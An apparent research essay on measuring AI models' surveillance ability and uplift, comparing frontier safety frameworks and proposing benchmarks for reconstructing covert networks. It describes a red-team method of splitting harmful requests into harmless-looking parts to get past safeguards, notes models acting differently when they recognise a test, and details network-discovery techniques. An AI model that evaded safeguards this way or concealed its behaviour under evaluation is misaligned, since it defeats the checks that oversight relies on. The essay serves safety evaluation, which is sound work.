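Anthropic tests whether its models refuse to help with surveillance and publishes the results. But Anthropic, Google and Meta have not set thresholds for how good a model can become at surveillance before it needs stronger safeguards, though all three have done so for chemical and biological weapons. Refusal tests can't replace such thresholds, because a model that refuses a task may still be very good at it.

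### Willingness, ability and uplift

Willingness is whether a model will help with a request, and ability is how well it performs when nothing makes it refuse. Uplift differs from both because it also depends on what the user could do without the model.

The earlier estimate used a phone with 40 leads. If a model declined to investigate any of them, that would show low willingness, but not how many people it could have named. If it agreed and named 27 people correctly, that would measure its ability. If an investigator could have found the same 27 without the model, its uplift would be only the time and money it saved.

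A model may be able to do much more than it does with its safeguards on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the company's pre-release tests of the model, describes CyberGym, a cybersecurity test in which a model tries to reproduce known flaws in open-source software. Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% of the flaws on a single try with all safeguards off, but scored zero with the default safeguards on. Anyone who saw only the second result might have concluded that the model was harmless because it lacked the skill.

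Measuring uplift requires human participants as well as a model. Anthropic came close to measuring it in two exercises during its biological-risk testing of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which quotes the results, 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within the 16-hour limit without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days. Since 16 hours is two working days, this suggests the model made people roughly seven times faster. But the figure is based on estimates by participants and graders, and a trial with a comparison group would provide much stronger evidence.

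### What the frameworks track

Many AI companies publish a safety framework that lists the dangerous capabilities they watch for and the safeguards they will add if a model reaches a threshold. Examples include Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, as of December 2025.

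| Company | Framework | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, as applied in mid-2026 | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields |
| Google | Version 3.1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment |
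| Meta | Version 2 | Chemical and biological risks; cybersecurity; loss of control |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biological and chemical risks; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |

None of the four tracks surveillance or the identification of people, and neither do the other policies that METR compared. A few categories cover related harms. Meta's cybersecurity category includes large-scale scams in which AI automates the choice of victims, and choosing them takes some of the same skills as profiling dissidents. But Meta's threshold is based on casualties and financial loss, so a model that could name every member of a protest movement would not reach it. Nvidia's list includes unlawful discrimination at scale, which shows that a framework can cover harms to people's rights as well as physical disasters.

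Companies revise these lists, but none of the following changes added surveillance. Meta's second version added loss of control, and Google's version 3.1 introduced a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. By August 2026 Anthropic had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

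The law leaves companies some choice over what to track. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in a passage METR quotes, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they have identified. A signatory that identified surveillance as a systemic risk would therefore have to define tiers for it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

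If a company did add surveillance to its tests, it would have to decide what to compare its model with. Google measures misuse against a baseline without generative AI. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices make biological or chemical weapons is set relative to the tools available in 2021. Under Meta's definition of an uplift study, the control group can use existing AI models.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Suppose an investigator can identify 10 of the 40 people without AI, 25 with last year's model and 30 with a new one. The new model adds 20 people on Google's baseline of no AI, but only five on Meta's baseline of existing models. If each release adds only a little to the one before it, a company that compares each new model with existing ones might never see a large jump, even if the total gain became very large.

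### Anthropic's surveillance tests

Anthropic's basic test of a model's willingness to facilitate harm uses single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Graders count a response as harmless if it does not facilitate the harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that 94.67% of responses were harmless when testers used the programming interface (API) without a system prompt (a set of standing instructions). In the Claude app, where Anthropic supplies a system prompt, 99.53% were harmless. Harmful responses were about 11 times as common without the system prompt.

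The API score is more relevant to organised surveillance, because anyone building an automated system is likely to use the API and write their own instructions. Neither score reflects the real-time monitoring that Anthropic adds when it releases a model. Both scores also pool all 16 policy areas, so they can rise or fall without any change in how the model handles surveillance. Most of the decline from the previous model came from questions about illegal drugs.

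The multi-turn tests are more informative because Anthropic scores surveillance separately. Its policy experts describe a fictional user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user in a conversation. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Each area has its own grading rules, so a 90% score on surveillance would not be equivalent to 90% on biological weapons.

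For Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic substantially revised the "tracking and surveillance" tests to keep up with new threats and forms of misuse, so scores from before and after the revision are not comparable, even for the same model. Anthropic shows the new scores in a chart and comments mainly on how they compare with those of earlier models. In the Claude app, Sonnet 5 did at least as well as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, in every category.

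Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 did worse on tracking and surveillance than Mythos 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported another decline in that area. In separate tests of coding and computer use, Opus 5.5 also refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model Anthropic compared. These results show that newer models aren't automatically more careful, but they don't show that real users got more help with surveillance, because the tests again left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products.

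A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the transcripts from a general audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much this awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. The audit was not a surveillance test, but awareness of being tested could also make a model look more cautious in a simulated conversation than it would be with a real operator.

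### Requests that look harmless in parts

In one of the surveillance tests, Sonnet 5 built a scheme for profiling people but declined to use it to classify social media posts. Anthropic counts this as an improvement because the model distinguished more clearly between an abstract framework and its use on real people. But a user could take the finished scheme to another model, and sorting posts into existing categories is probably easier than designing the categories.

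Much of the work of reconstructing a network can be split into requests that look harmless on their own, such as tidying a table or debugging a program, even though a request to find every member of a dissident group would be plainly suspicious. In Anthropic's single-turn tests without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 gave harmful responses to about 3% of openly harmful requests and refused 0.59% of harmless ones. If an operator split a job into five harmless-looking parts, and the model refused each at that 0.59% rate, all five would get through about 97% of the time. These rates are averages over all 16 policy areas, so the calculation is only a rough guide to surveillance.

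Cybersecurity testing provides direct evidence that splitting a task can work. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to help exploit publicly known software flaws. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, the testers instead broke the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's rules allow. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one, with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps.

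Anthropic argues that this took a lot of manual work and that weaker models could probably have achieved similar results alone. But Fable 5.1 contributed to those four exploits without information about the target or the overall objective, so a test that counted refusals of the full request would have missed its contribution. Splitting up the task may be even easier for surveillance. Somebody has to write the part of a cyberattack that does the damage, and a safeguard can look for that part, but a table that matches aliases to names may look the same whether it comes from a fraud investigation or a secret police file.

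Anthropic's newer tests for influence operations partly address this. They use 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and the harms they cover include profiling dissidents and activists. Some requests look like ordinary work, such as classifying posts or structuring data, and partial help towards a harmful outcome counts as a failure. But the simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose during the conversation, which gives the model a chance to detect it. A real operator can keep the purpose hidden by starting a new conversation for each part of the task.

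Grading partial help as harmful also has a drawback, because a model that refused every task that could be part of a surveillance operation would turn away researchers, journalists and most people who work with data. A developer can reasonably allow such tasks, but it then needs a separate measure of how much they help surveillance when combined.

Anthropic already has a test for influence operations. It measures how well a helpful-only version of a model, which has little or no training to refuse, can plan and run a simulated covert campaign. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range for the second tier of Anthropic's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and the targets were simulated people. A similar test for reconstructing covert networks would have some of the same problems, but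 it would at least measure models' ability.

### Would a surveillance threshold make sense?

One argument for a threshold is scale, since one system can cover all of a country's mobile networks, as in Mali. Another is that much of the harm is irreversible. Once a government knows who belongs to a movement, nobody can undo that, whereas a company can repair a software flaw after an attack. Surveillance can also entrench those in power by exposing the people most likely to organise against them. Anthropic already has a threshold for AI that automates research, partly because such AI could rapidly upset the global balance of power. A lasting shift of power within one country could be just as serious for its people.

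Meta's framework suggests why companies might leave surveillance out. It covers only risks that meet four criteria. The table applies these criteria to network reconstruction, which Meta does not discuss.

| Criterion | What Meta requires | Does reconstruction meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path to the harm that testers can simulate | Yes, since documented operations already include most of the steps |
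| Catastrophic | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm | Possibly for the persecution of a whole movement, but not for most single cases |
| Net new | Existing tools without general-purpose AI could not achieve it at that scale, at that cost or for that actor | Probably for a small private actor, less clearly for a rich state |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | The harm is immediate, or no feasible measure can remedy it | Partly, since a government can free a prisoner but nobody can undo a killing |

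The second criterion is the hardest to meet. Surveillance usually harms people one at a time, through an arrest or by frightening an activist, and no single event resembles the release of a pathogen. Meta says that gradual or partly remediable harms are still serious, and that it handles them through other safety processes. A supporter of this approach could add that a framework that tracked every serious harm would lose focus on the few that could kill very large numbers of people.

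Google's framework includes harmful manipulation, even though Google expects that harm to develop more slowly and concludes that the slower pace weighs against very burdensome security measures. The framework's lower tier, for significant harm, would suit surveillance better than a threshold for catastrophe. Google has so far applied that tier only to chemical, biological and similar weapons, machine-learning research, and misalignment, but it says it may add other risks.

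A new category would still need a clear threshold. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what score would have put Mythos 5.2 over its threshold for novel biological weapons, and that such decisions are based on overall impressions. Surveillance would be at least as hard to judge, because fraud prevention and debt collection routinely use the same skill. The threshold could be based on cost, as Meta's already is for cyberattacks and scams, but it would be hard to set because the earlier estimate of the saving on one phone varied so widely.

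Another objection is that a threshold would not stop the most dangerous users. Anybody can download an open-weight model, so a state can run one on its own computers, and Mali's platform already works with a local model. Under Google's framework, the added risk from releasing a model counts as low if equally capable models with few safeguards are already public.

This is a good argument against expecting too much from safeguards on any one model, but a weaker argument against testing. The operators who used VPNs to reach Claude probably had no equally convenient alternative. A threshold could also matter most to companies that release open-weight models, since they cannot withdraw a model once people have copied it. An ability test would be useful even if it led to no restrictions, because legislators and people at risk would learn what surveillers can now do.

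The hardest objection to a threshold is that it could lead developers to block network reconstruction altogether, which would stop lawful uses and protect criminals as well as dissidents. Supporters can answer that a threshold need not mean a ban. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a compromise for biology and cybersecurity. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in both fields, while organisations with beneficial projects can apply for Mythos 5.2.

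Vetting of this kind works less well for surveillance. A developer can check that an applicant is a hospital or a security company, and most such organisations don't want to start an epidemic or attack a power grid. But the surveillance customer with the best credentials may be the one most likely to misuse the model. A developer would have to examine the courts, warrants and political conditions under which an agency works, and keep doing so after granting access. The consultant in Mali worked with state intelligence, and would presumably have passed any check limited to whether the customer was a genuine government body.

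## What automated test would measure the whole task?

To measure how much of a covert network an agent can reconstruct, testers need a full list of the network's members, which they seldom have in real cases. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 of the anonymous search histories that AOL released in 2006, and it named the people behind ten of them. Public evidence supported all ten names, but nobody knows how many of the 40 histories contained enough to identify someone, so the agent's recall is unknown. If testers invent the network, they have the full list from the start.

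### Hidden groups in an artificial world

In the early 2000s, US defence researchers tested software on invented networks in the Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD) programme. *The KOJAK Group Finder* (Adibi, Chalupsky and colleagues, 2004) describes one of the systems. Its test data came from a simulated world of about 10,000 people with 100,000 links between them. Some people belonged to groups that carried out attacks, and they could also belong to harmless ones. The software received the names of some members of a group, along with traces such as phone calls and emails, and had to find the rest.

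The testers could make the evidence worse by hiding up to half of what happened in the simulated world, altering up to a quarter of the evidence, and adding irrelevant records that resembled the real clues.

KOJAK began with logical rules that picked out people whose membership the evidence proved, such as someone who had taken part in an attack by a known group. It then searched for people whose activity was closely related to theirs, using a measure called mutual information:

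I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about what person Y is doing at a given time, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows what X is doing. If two people each make calls on half of all days and choose their days independently, the mutual information I is zero. If they always call on the same days, I is one bit, the most it can be in this example.

The table shows average results for groups with some known members. The F-score extends the earlier F1 score so that precision P and recall R can have different weights:

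F = (1 + b²)PR / (b²P + R)

where b is 1.5, which gives recall more weight than precision.

| Evidence | Precision | Recall | F-score | Recall with rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81% | 87% | 0.85 | 53% |
| More clutter | 59% | 86% | 0.74 | 53% |
| Less complete | 70% | 72% | 0.71 | 52% |
| More clutter and less complete | 88% | 66% | 0.75 | 50% |

The rules made no mistakes but found only about half the members, and that half includes the members whose names the software was given. The statistical search therefore contributed less than one would assume from the recall column. If the final lists kept everyone the rules had found, the search found about 72% of the remaining members on the plain data and 32% on the hardest data. A test of AI agents should leave the members an agent already knows out of its score.

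The F-score can also mislead. KOJAK scored higher on the hardest data than on data that was merely less complete, because it used a stricter cut-off on the hardest data. The stricter cut-off produced a list with fewer outsiders but also fewer members, and the F-score doesn't show that trade-off. Whether 12% or 30% of a list are outsiders makes a big difference to the people on it.

The University of Southern California's *KOJAK* (2006), the project's final report, gives the results of three evaluations across the whole EELD programme. KOJAK came first each time, with F-scores of 0.505, 0.680 and 0.498. These are well below the scores in the table, perhaps because the evaluations included groups with no known members. The last one also used a world ten times as large. KOJAK could process a world of that size in minutes on a desktop computer of the time, so an AI agent would have to do much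 better to justify its price.

### Searching on a budget

KOJAK sent outside databases only one targeted query about each known member, because access might cost money or require a warrant. Later researchers treated choosing which people to look up as the main problem.

In *Selective Network Discovery via Deep Reinforcement Learning on Embedded Spaces*, Morales, Caceres and Eliassi-Rad (2020) trained software to find hidden members through trial and error. The software starts from one member and repeatedly picks a visible person it has not yet investigated. Each pick reveals whether that person is a member and who their contacts are. Training rewards later discoveries as well as immediate ones, but at a discount. If the reward halves with each step, for example, a member found immediately is worth 1 and a member found two steps later is worth 1/4. The software may therefore investigate an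 outsider who seems likely to lead to members.

In one test, the researchers hid two groups of 40 in a network of 4,000, two to three hops apart. Everyone in a group knew everyone else in it. All the methods found the group they started in, but the simpler ones had trouble reaching the other group and never found all of it. The trained software found every member of both groups. It also found every member of artificial groups hidden in two real networks of Facebook pages.

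This was easier than a real investigation for two reasons. The hidden groups were denser than their surroundings, whereas Januar and colleagues found that covert networks are not distinctively dense. The software also received feedback after every pick on whether it had found a member, which a surveiller may need months and a trial to find out.

Whether a learned strategy beats a simple rule depends on the network. In *Understanding the Limitations of Network Online Learning* (2020), LaRock, Sakharov and colleagues tested software that tries to reveal as many people as possible with a fixed number of queries. In networks with ties placed at random, every method did equally well. In one type of network with hubs, always querying the person with the most visible ties was close to the best possible strategy. Learning had an advantage only where some people had far more ties than others and the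 network also divided into strong communities. A test that used only one kind of network could therefore greatly underrate or overrate an agent.

Which version of the software performs best can also depend on the query budget. In one of the networks where learning helped, one version led until it had queried about a quarter of the people, and then another overtook it. Testers would have missed this if they had recorded only the final score.

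### Building the world

A test of AI agents must give them messages to read as well as ties to follow. The testers could invent a town of 20,000 people with jobs, relatives, clubs and phone numbers, and place a covert group of 60 among them. *Got a Secret?* (2026) uses a small version of this idea to study whether AI agents leak private information. It gives each agent an invented private profile, so a program can check every leak against the known facts.

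The test could take the group's structure from real cases. Elsisy, Mandviwalla and colleagues (2021), in *A network generator for covert network structures*, made altered copies of two Montreal drug networks, Caviar and Ciel. Their software keeps the density of ties within and between subgroups, and between leaders and subordinates, but changes who is tied to whom. Caviar's main leader lay on more of the shortest paths between members than anyone else, while Ciel's probable leader ranked seventh on that measure. An agent that always suspects the top-ranked person would do well on copies of Caviar and badly on copies of Ciel.

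*A Synthetic Network Generator for Covert Network Analytics* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, explains how police could share such data. The police replace names with numbers, and the software reduces the network to probabilities of ties between types of member. Researchers then generate new networks from those probabilities. A setting controls how much the copies differ from the original. At the value the researchers used, about one in ten of the weakest ties disappears and a similar share becomes stronger. The copies contain no personal details, but they have the same gaps as the original, so if police never noticed a courier, no copy will reproduce the courier's position.

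Language models can write the messages, but they are less reliable at deciding who writes to whom and when. *Graphs Meet AI Agents* (2025), a survey, reports that simulated people controlled by language models can reproduce several features of real social networks, such as the tendency of two people with a shared contact to form a tie. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations with real email from the energy company Enron and an internet standards body, and found serious problems. Without intervention, the simulated people gradually stopped initiating conversations. When the researchers kept conversations going by inserting real messages from 10% of the people, the others wrote too much.

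Miao and colleagues improved the timing with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each message makes another more likely for a while. In the version they used, the rate at which person i becomes active at time t is

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ(t) + Σ αᵢβe^(−β(t − tₖ))

where μᵢ is the person's usual rate for that hour of the week and the sum covers their earlier messages, sent at times tₖ. The value of α sets how much each message raises the rate, and β sets how quickly the effect fades. Compared with waking everyone at fixed intervals, this cut the error in the drop in activity at weekends from 0.55 to 0.05, and the error in the share of two-way ties from 0.31 to 0.11.

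A Hawkes process without any language model matched the overall shape of the networks even better, though it was worse at reproducing short exchanges between people. This suggests that, for an invented town, a statistical model could set most of the ties and the timing, and a language model could write messages to fit. The testers would also have to invent events to keep people talking, since Miao and colleagues' solution relied on real emails.

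The invented town should include outsiders who are easy to mistake for members, such as a choir that arranges rehearsals in a private chat, a journalist who interviews several members, or someone who shares a member's name. Ko and colleagues left such near-duplicates out of InferLink, which tests whether agents can match people across two invented tables. Each table had only ten records, and exactly one person appeared in both. Only 0.3% of the town's people would belong to the group, so the base-rate problem would be far more severe than in InferLink.

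### One seizure and a fixed budget

The test begins with a simulated seizure of one member's phone. The agent may search the town's invented records and ask to capture a few more phones or accounts. It gets no feedback during the test on whether a name is right. At the end it submits a list of suspected members, its confidence in each, and the ties it believes they have.

The test limits the agent's searches of the records, its further captures, and its tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The token limit restricts how much the agent can read and reason. A capture should sometimes fail, because the earlier estimates showed that access to phones and accounts greatly affects how far a surveiller can get. Running the same world with no further captures would measure how well the agent reads and matches. Allowing three would also measure how well it chooses what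 to capture.

The simulation should also have a clock. If members hear of the arrest after a day and start deleting messages, a fast agent gains an advantage that a test without a clock would not measure.

Testers can then vary the conditions.

| Condition | Easier | Standard | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group structure | A few hubs | Ties placed at random | Small cells with few links |
| First phone seized | An organiser's | An average member's | One from an isolated cell |
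| Records available | All | 75% | 50%, with some false entries |
| Members' care | Real names in chats | Aliases | Aliases, deletion and false details |

The labels are predictions, and the test is partly meant to check them. For example, hubs help a surveiller only a little at one hop but a great deal at two.

Testing every combination of conditions would require 81 settings. With ten worlds per setting and $100 of computing per run, that would cost $81,000 per model. Changing one condition at a time from the standard setting needs only nine settings and costs $9,000. The cheaper design could miss conditions that are much harder together than separately, such as careful members and incomplete records, so testers should add a few combined settings.

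### What the agent has to beat

The simplest comparison is contact-following, which means investigating people in order of how often they communicated with known members. A slightly more complex rule is to pick the person with ties to the most known members. Personalised PageRank, another old method, uses a random walk that starts at a known member, follows ties at random and regularly jumps back to the start. It ranks people by how often the walk would visit them. Morales and colleagues found that it worked better than several more complex ranking methods.

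None of these methods can read messages, so comparing them with an agent would exaggerate what the agent adds. A fairer test would include a combined system, in which a language model turns the messages into a table of people and contacts and one of the older methods selects whom to pursue. If this system did as well as the full agent, most of the agent's benefit would come from reading the messages rather than from planning.

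Last year's model belongs in the comparison too. The comparison with a human investigator needs human participants and a separate trial.

### Scoring one case

In one world, the group has 60 members and the police know one, so 59 remain. The agent names 30 people, and 24 of them are members. Its precision is 24/30, or 80%, and its recall is 24/59, or 41%.

The recall figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many members the agent could have found. Since the testers built the world, they can count the members who left a usable trace in the records the agent could reach. If there were 40 such members, the agent found 60% of them, and better reasoning could not have raised its recall above 68%.

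Two agents that stop at different levels of precision are hard to compare, so the main score should be recall at a fixed precision, calculated from the agent's confidence ratings. If 18 of its 20 most confident names are right, its recall at 90% precision is 18/59, or 31%. Testers should choose the confidence cut-off on practice worlds and apply it to new ones, because a real surveiller can't adjust it after seeing the answers. KOJAK's testers predicted their cut-offs from the type of data, and their F-scores were only about 6% below the best possible.

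If the tokens, searches and captures cost $200, each of the 24 correct members costs about $8. If a person then spends half an hour checking each of the 30 names, at $25 a name, the cost per correct member rises to about $40. Testers should report both figures.

The most informative result is the number of members found as spending rises. The figures in this table are imaginary and assume that both methods work at 80% precision.

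| Spending | Contact-following | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 9 members | 7 members |
| $100 | 12 members | 15 members |
| $200 | 15 members | 24 members |
| $400 | 16 members | 27 members |

The table gives both of the earlier measures of what an agent adds, here compared with contact-following. At $200, the agent finds nine more members than contact-following does, which is its gain in reach. The agent finds 15 members for $100, while contact-following needs $200 to find as many, so the cost ratio at that level is 2. There is no cost ratio for 24 members because contact-following never finds that many. A surveiller with only $50 would do better without the agent.

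A reconstruction includes ties as well as names, so the test should also score the ties. Suppose the group has 120 ties, and 30 of them connect the 25 people now known, including the seed. If the agent reports 28 ties and 21 are correct, its precision on ties is 75%. Its recall is 70% for ties among the known members but only 18% for ties in the whole group. The surveiller would understand this part of the network fairly well but know almost nothing about the rest.

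A single world is too few to estimate precision reliably. Even if the 30 names were independent of one another, a measured precision of 80% would be compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 90%. The uncertainty is larger than that because the names are not independent, since one wrong guess about a chat can put several outsiders on the list. In Ko and colleagues' film-rating test, Claude 4.5 identified 53% of people on average from two ratings each, but the results varied by about 19 percentage points across three samples. Testers therefore need many worlds and should report the spread between them as well as the average.

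### What could make the score wrong

An agent may recognise the network from its training data, because the Enron emails and the main terrorist and drug networks have been public for years. Changing the names gives little protection if the network has a distinctive shape. Testing on new worlds largely solves this problem, provided the testers keep them private. As a check, they can ask the model to name members without showing it any evidence. If it does better than chance, information about the network has leaked.

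Invented text creates a different problem, because a language model may write messages that contain just the clues an investigator needs. Real chats are full of jokes, misunderstandings and references that nobody outside the group can follow. Lermen and colleagues write that it isn't clear how to construct realistic synthetic data for identifying people. Testers can check the invented messages by giving a simple program only the word counts from each person's messages. If the program can separate members from outsiders, the writing style reveals who belongs. Testers should also use different models to write the messages and to investigate them, in case a model recognises patterns in its own writing.

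Tidy text would make the score too high, but other simplifications could make it too low. A real person leaves years of photographs, purchases and posts, far more than testers are likely to invent. The agent also has no access to the open web, which supplied much of the evidence in earlier experiments. The score is therefore safer for comparing agents than for predicting how many members of a real group an agent would find.

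Safeguards hid Sonnet 5's ability in CyberGym, and refusals could also hide a model's ability in this test. In InferLink, Ko and colleagues gave models the same pairs of tables with different requests.

| Model | Asked an ordinary business question | Asked to find anyone in both tables | Same request, with an instruction to protect privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40% | 48% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 85% | 0% |
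| Claude 4.5 | 77% | 92% | 7% |

The percentages show how often each model identified the person who appeared in both tables. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently, but the wording of a request could still hide what they can do. A developer can avoid this by testing a helpful-only version of the model. Outside testers who don't have access to one should at least count refusals separately. Lermen and colleagues grouped 22 of their 33 scientists under "refusals or abstentions", so their result doesn't show how many of the 22 the agent was unable to identify.

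A low score may also reflect poor scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools, manages its memory and divides up its work. Lermen and colleagues would have greatly underestimated the risk if they had used only a plain search, without the reasoning stage. Several teams should therefore try to improve the scaffolding on practice worlds before the real test, and the best result should count. Even that result is a minimum, because a determined surveiller may spend longer on the problem than the testers did.

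### Invented worlds, volunteers and archives

Testers could use data from real people instead of an invented town. Volunteers might form a secret group for a month and communicate on study phones. Testers could also use archival records of groups that hid from the police, such as the suffragettes, whose aliases historians have partly matched to real names.

| Question | Invented world | Volunteers | Historical archive |
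|---|---|---|---|
| How realistic is the behaviour? | Least realistic | Real writing, but little to fear | Real secrecy, but often in letters and police files |
| Do testers know every member? | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Might the model know the answer? | Unlikely in a new world | Unlikely | Likely if the archive is online |
| Who could the test harm? | Nobody directly | Volunteers and people who write to them | Survivors, informers and their families |
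| How easily can testers repeat it? | Very easily | With difficulty | Easily, but with the same few groups |

Consent is hard to obtain because a volunteer can agree to let an agent read her phone, but she can't agree for the sister who messages her about an illness. Giving volunteers separate phones for the test reduces this risk, but it also removes much of the ordinary clutter that makes a real phone hard to interpret. Volunteers also know they can only lose a game, so they may be less careful than people who fear prison, or more careful for a month than anyone could be for years.

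The oldest archives are the safest to use because everyone in them is dead. Files from more recent regimes could expose informers or victims who are still alive, and an agent might identify people the police never found. An archive's list of members also comes from the investigation itself, so if an agent names someone who isn't on it, there may be no way to tell whether the agent made a mistake or found a member the police missed.

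Invented worlds are the best choice for routine tests because a developer can run them before every release without exposing anyone. A small volunteer study could then check whether they measure the right thing. If five agents ranked in roughly the same order in the study and the invented worlds, the invented worlds would deserve more trust. If the order changed, the testers would need to make the worlds more realistic before anyone relied on the scores. An archive would be most useful for checking whether the invented members hide in the ways real people did.

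### What to publish

A test that automatically scores an agent can also train one. Morales and colleagues' software learned entirely on artificial networks and then worked on the structure of real Facebook networks. Anyone with a program that generates realistic towns, hides groups in them and scores every guess could use it to train a better surveillance agent, so releasing the program may be more dangerous than releasing any single result.

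Lermen and colleagues published only a general description of their method and withheld the agent, its prompts, its tool settings, the matching code and the processed data. Ko and colleagues published code for InferLink but withheld the identities of the real people their agents had found and the evidence that led to them. Both approaches are reasonable, since InferLink's ten-row tables are very different from a working investigation. A full test of network reconstruction would be much closer to one, which is a reason to withhold as much as Lermen and colleagues did.

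The developer should withhold the generator, the hidden worlds, the best scaffolding and the records of successful runs, which would amount to instructions. Keeping the worlds private also stops later models from learning the answers. The developer can still publish its score definitions, the range of conditions, the results for each model and each older method, the costs and the error rates. Legislators and people at risk need these figures, which would help a surveiller very little.

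Deciding whether to publish results on the members' precautions is harder. If deleting messages every day cut recall by half, knowing this would help both dissidents and traffickers. Much of this advice is already public, so publishing broad findings probably adds little to what a careful criminal knows, and it may help people who have never had to think about surveillance. Detailed findings about which traces exposed members are more useful to someone conducting surveillance and should stay private.

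If the test is secret, outsiders can't run it to check the scores. A developer could choose easy conditions for its competitors' models or weak scaffolding for its own, and nobody outside the company would be able to tell. To allow some checking, the developer could release one small sample world along with the older methods, which are already public. Independent evaluators could run the complete test under a confidentiality agreement and publish their own scores.

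## How could a trial compare investigators with and without agents?

An automated test in which an agent names 24 of 59 hidden members measures the agent's ability, but not how much it adds to what a surveiller could already do. This uplift depends on the surveiller, so testers have to measure people as well as models.

A skilled model may add little to what people can do without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 527 people with little relevant training planned simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some had a pre-release AI model and others had only ordinary internet search. Expert reviewers rated 19% to 69% of the model's instruction as expert-level, depending on the type of weapon, but the model improved people's plans enough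 to meet the study's threshold only for radiological weapons.

### Four ways to work on the same case

A trial could use invented case files like those in the automated test. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) tested language models on similar material, in which only some of the field reports were relevant to the case. The testers would randomly assign participants to different ways of working, called arms.

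| Arm | Who works on the case | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | A person with a search engine and link-analysis software, which charts who is in contact with whom | What the surveiller could already do |
| Agent added | A person with the same tools and an AI agent | Uplift, by comparison with ordinary tools |
| Agent alone | An agent with no human help | Whether the person contributes anything |
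| Agent with checker | An agent, with a person checking only its final names | How much a little human time improves the list |

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people alone, AI alone and the two together. They define two ratios:

U = HAI / H and S = HAI / max(H, AI)

H is how well people do alone, AI is how well the agent does alone, and HAI is how well they do together. Suppose people name 12 members, the agent names 20, and the two together name 24. Then U is 24/12, or 2, because the agent doubles the number people find alone, and S is 24/20, or 1.2, because people add only a fifth to the number the agent finds alone.

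A trial could miss a large risk if it has no arm in which agents work alone. The UK government's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. In this randomised trial, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that RAND's earlier study of human uplift found no statistically significant benefit from AI. They then tested agents from April 2026 and concluded that AI had made offensive cyber skills much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

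That comparison used newer models and also removed human direction. Running the agent alone on the same cases, with the same model, would separate the two effects. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) did something similar by running autonomous agents on a competition's new challenges while people were attempting them.

The testers should recruit novices and trained analysts separately, since an average across both groups would represent neither private actors nor police. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, describes a competition run by the company Hack The Box, with 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams gained from agents, while less-skilled teams did worse with them. Teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so those with agents may have differed in other ways, but the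 result gives good reason not to assume that everyone benefits equally.

### Fixing the outcomes in advance

Before the trial starts, the testers should commit to measuring four outcomes: members correctly named, outsiders wrongly named, hours worked and money spent. They should also choose one main outcome, such as the number of members named at 90% precision within a fixed budget. If the agent made no difference, testing four independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would still give a 19% chance of at least one apparent effect.

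Gupta and colleagues guard against false positives from multiple comparisons with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this strict correction can hide real risks, and want researchers to report results with and without it. Their advice makes sense for the secondary outcomes here, because overlooking a dangerous agent could do more harm than investigating a false alarm.

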